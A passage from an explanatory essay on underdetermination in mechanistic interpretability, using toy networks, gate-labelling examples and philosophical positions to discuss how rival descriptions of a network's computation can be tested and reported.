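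- The Lagrangian formulation uses position and velocity, v. It subtracts potential energy from kinetic energy, L = ½mv² − ½kx², and applies the rule d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x. The result is that mass times acceleration equals −kx.
- The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum, p. It adds the two energies, H = p²/2m + ½kx², and applies two rules, dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. These give dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx, which together also make mass times acceleration equal −kx.

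Méloux and colleagues use this pair to illustrate contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence doesn't favour either of two theories that posit different things. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability may face a similar limit. But for the spring, p = mv translates each formulation into the other, so the two are close to notational variants. No measurement of the spring would help to settle whether velocity or momentum is more fundamental.

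Many ties between descriptions of networks are less permanent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on underdetermination to circuits and describes underdetermination as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence. More evidence can break such a tie. For example, a single swap distinguished the two XOR formulas even though their outputs are identical. A tie can also depend on the rules for what counts as a description, as it does when the alignment map is unrestricted.

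### Pragmatists, realists and pluralists

People also disagree about whether a tie matters. In an invented example, an XOR network decides whether a parcel needs a customs form. Input a is 1 if the sender is inside a customs union, and input b is 1 if the recipient is. A parcel needs a form if exactly one is inside. One researcher thinks this is the counting network and another thinks it is the difference network, and both descriptions fit every training example. The office using the network then plans to handle parcels between territories that belong only partly to the union, which its software codes as ½. For the input (½, ½), the counting description predicts a form and the difference description predicts none.

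On the pragmatic view, a description is good enough if it supports the prediction or control that someone wants. This resembles constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's position that we can accept a theory because it predicts what we observe, without believing its account of what we can't observe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the pragmatic position more exact by proposing that researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, how much each question counts, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's similar move from ambitious reverse engineering to research that the team can check on proxy tasks.

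If every parcel travels between ordinary countries, a pragmatist can use either description. If the pragmatist's list of questions includes the input (½, ½), at most one description is good enough. The office could run the network on that input instead of using a description. But a description is most useful for inputs that nobody has thought to run, and a pragmatist's list doesn't include those.

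Realists think understanding a network requires knowing the steps it takes. In the customs example, the swap between (0,1) and (1,0) uses only familiar inputs, but it shows which network the office has. We can then use that network's steps to work out the answer for (½, ½). This is the best argument for realism, but a component that is inactive on all familiar inputs may become active on a new one, so the network's true steps on the training examples may differ from its steps on other inputs.

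Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for anyone who wants a unique explanation. A description would have to account for all of the network's internal states, and leaving out any component would require a causal reason. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between descriptions, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They also point out that people prefer a single coherent story, which is a reason to distrust the feeling that there must be one.

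Pluralists think that different descriptions answer different questions. A customs officer may ask when the network requests a form, and the answer is when exactly one party is inside the union. An engineer may ask how the network decides, and the answer is that it counts the parties inside. Both descriptions are true. But the counting and difference descriptions are rival answers to the engineer's question, so pluralism doesn't make both of them right.

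All three positions support running the same experiment for this decision. They differ more when no available test separates the descriptions. A pragmatist can stop there if both descriptions are useful, while a realist has to admit that the steps of the computation are still unknown.

### One device that computes both AND and OR

Some equally good descriptions differ in what they take the values in a device to stand for. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. A low voltage is between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, and a high voltage is between 1.0 and 1.5 volts.

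| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If low is 1 and high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other. Swapping the labels also turns XOR into "both inputs are the same". Some functions, such as NOT, don't change, but they are rare among functions with many inputs. The swap leaves 4 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs unchanged, but only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs.

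The problem also arises outside logic gates. A box that turns 1 volt and 2 volts into 3 volts adds if the voltages stand for the numbers themselves, but it multiplies if they stand for base-10 logarithms, because the inputs are then 10 and 100 and the output is 1,000.

No intervention on the gate alone can decide between AND and OR, because both labellings describe the same voltages and the same changes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) separates an observer's labels from the causal organisation of a system, and points out that labels don't cause a gate to switch. In the customs network, swapping the labels everywhere produces a notational variant of the counting description, not the difference description.

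The philosopher Oron Shagrir raised a related problem about how to group values. He describes a device whose two inputs and output can each be at low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Grouping medium with high gives OR, while grouping medium with low gives AND. Here both descriptions are coarser versions of the same three-level table. Choosing a cut-off for a neuron's activation raises the same problem.

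### Content, function and physical structure

Shagrir chooses among descriptions by content, meaning what the system's states represent. He describes a system as an OR gate if it moves an arm when either of two sensors is active, and as an AND gate if it moves the arm only when both are, as *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* recounts. For his device with three voltage levels, the choice depends on whether a medium voltage represents movement or no movement. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* treats content as a gloss that theorists add. Shagrir objects that the computation would then be partly a gloss too.

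Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, choose between descriptions by looking at the system's function in its surroundings. They imagine a plankton with two light sensors that swims up if both detect bright light, drifts if neither does, and otherwise moves sideways. If the animal is looking for food near the surface, what matters is whether it swims up, so its visual system computes AND. If it is getting away from competitors, what matters is whether it moves at all, so the system computes OR. Gualtiero Piccinini also appeals to function but considers the system only as far as its sensors and muscles. He would usually choose the three-level description because it uses every difference the system can detect.

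A part can also get its function from neighbouring parts. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions combines signals about an approaching object's size and speed. Biologists found that earlier parts of the neuron compress the signals roughly logarithmically, a middle part adds them, and a later part reverses the compression. The neuron as a whole therefore multiplies the signals. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that the middle part still computes both a sum and a product, and that its neighbours only use the product.

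Joe Dewhurst relies on physical structure alone, such as the exact voltages. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions.

These proposals don't help equally with a trained network:

- *Physical structure* is enough for choosing between rival algorithms, because they differ in how internal states affect one another. A strict version would be too fine. Doubling a ReLU neuron's activation and halving its output weights would count as a new computation, although the rest of the network would behave exactly as before.
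- *Wider function* usually settles the labels at the two ends. In the customs example, the software determines what the inputs stand for and prints a form when the output is 1. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) supports this approach by treating trained networks as mechanisms with the purpose of computing. It is less helpful for a general language model, which people use for many purposes.
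- *Content* gives researchers natural names for features, such as "Texas". Whether a network's internal vectors represent anything by themselves is disputed, and the evidence for such a name comes from the same recordings and interventions as before.

When a part is labelled by relying on its neighbours, their labels may be just as uncertain. In a network, following the chain of neighbours often leads to inputs and outputs that people have already labelled. The labels in between can still be chosen freely, but changing them consistently only gives the same description in different notation.

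### Requiring several kinds of evidence

Another response to a tie is to ask for more kinds of evidence. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, propose explanations with four connected levels. For a model that recalls facts, these would be:

1. *The problem:* given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", return the missing item, Paris.
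2. *The algorithm:* raise the scores of items that go with France, with capitals and with both, combine the scores, and choose the highest.
3. *The basic operations:* use a memory in which a "key" detects a pattern and a matching "value" adds information.
4. *The implementation:* locate these memories in particular MLP or attention layers.

As with Marr's levels, findings at one level constrain the others. Vilas and colleagues also want predictions that differ from those of untrained models and rival mechanisms, tests on both natural and artificial prompts, and checks on whether the mechanism stays the same across subjects and models. Above all, they want severe tests, which a description would probably fail if it were wrong. The interventions that supported the coset account of group multiplication don't meet this standard, because they produced the same supporting evidence in a network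 that couldn't have been using cosets as proposed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also draws on neuroscience. It organises five principles into a repeating procedure for inferring mechanisms from observations.

Requiring several kinds of evidence works best when the results agree. If they conflict, even counting how many criteria favour each description may not produce a winner:

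| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on interventions | A | B | C |
| Success on new inputs | B | C | A |
| Short description | C | A | B |

Description A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Vilas and colleagues recommend revising all the levels together when one changes, but this doesn't determine which result to give up if results conflict.

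Real criteria can also conflict. Vilas and colleagues note that researchers typically look for mechanisms that don't depend on a network's random starting point. But He and colleagues found that language models differing only in their starting point needed either two or three attention heads to carry an answer. A description that names the exact heads can be right about one model but fail to generalise. A vaguer description can fix this, but it can leave out where the mechanism is located. Researchers can resolve the conflict by deciding whether their claim is about one model or all of them.

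Researchers can rank their criteria before they see the results. For a claim about internal steps, it makes sense to require success on interventions first and to report the description's length and generality separately, because a single combined score would hide any conflict between the criteria.

### A sample report of an undecided result

Suppose a small invented network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. A report on it could look like this:

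- *Behaviour:* The network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 99. Its output is within 0.1 of the correct sum on 98% of inputs.
- *Surviving descriptions:* In description A, an early component adds X and Y, and a later one adds Z to that subtotal. In description B, the later component adds X, Y and Z directly and ignores the subtotal.
- *What they share:* Both place X, Y, Z and the subtotal in the same four directions of the residual stream, and both predict the same output for every input.
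- *Where they differ:* They disagree about whether the later component uses the subtotal.
- *Tests run:* We used a rotation to find the directions, then replaced X, Y and the subtotal together in 1,000 pairs of new inputs. The output matched both descriptions in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for a rotation of the same size on an untrained copy. Setting the early component's output to zero reduced accuracy to 61%. This fits A, but the component also writes other information, so the result doesn't rule out B.
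- *What depends on the choice:* Either description is enough for predicting sums in the tested range. Anyone who wants to change the sum by editing the subtotal needs to know which is right.
- *Next test:* Use the inputs 2, 3 and 4. After the early component has written the subtotal, 5, replace it with 6 and leave X, Y and Z alone. Description A predicts 10 and description B predicts 9. A result in between, such as 9.5, would suggest that the network uses both routes. Repeat this with 50 other inputs, and check each time that the change to the subtotal has not altered X, Y or Z.
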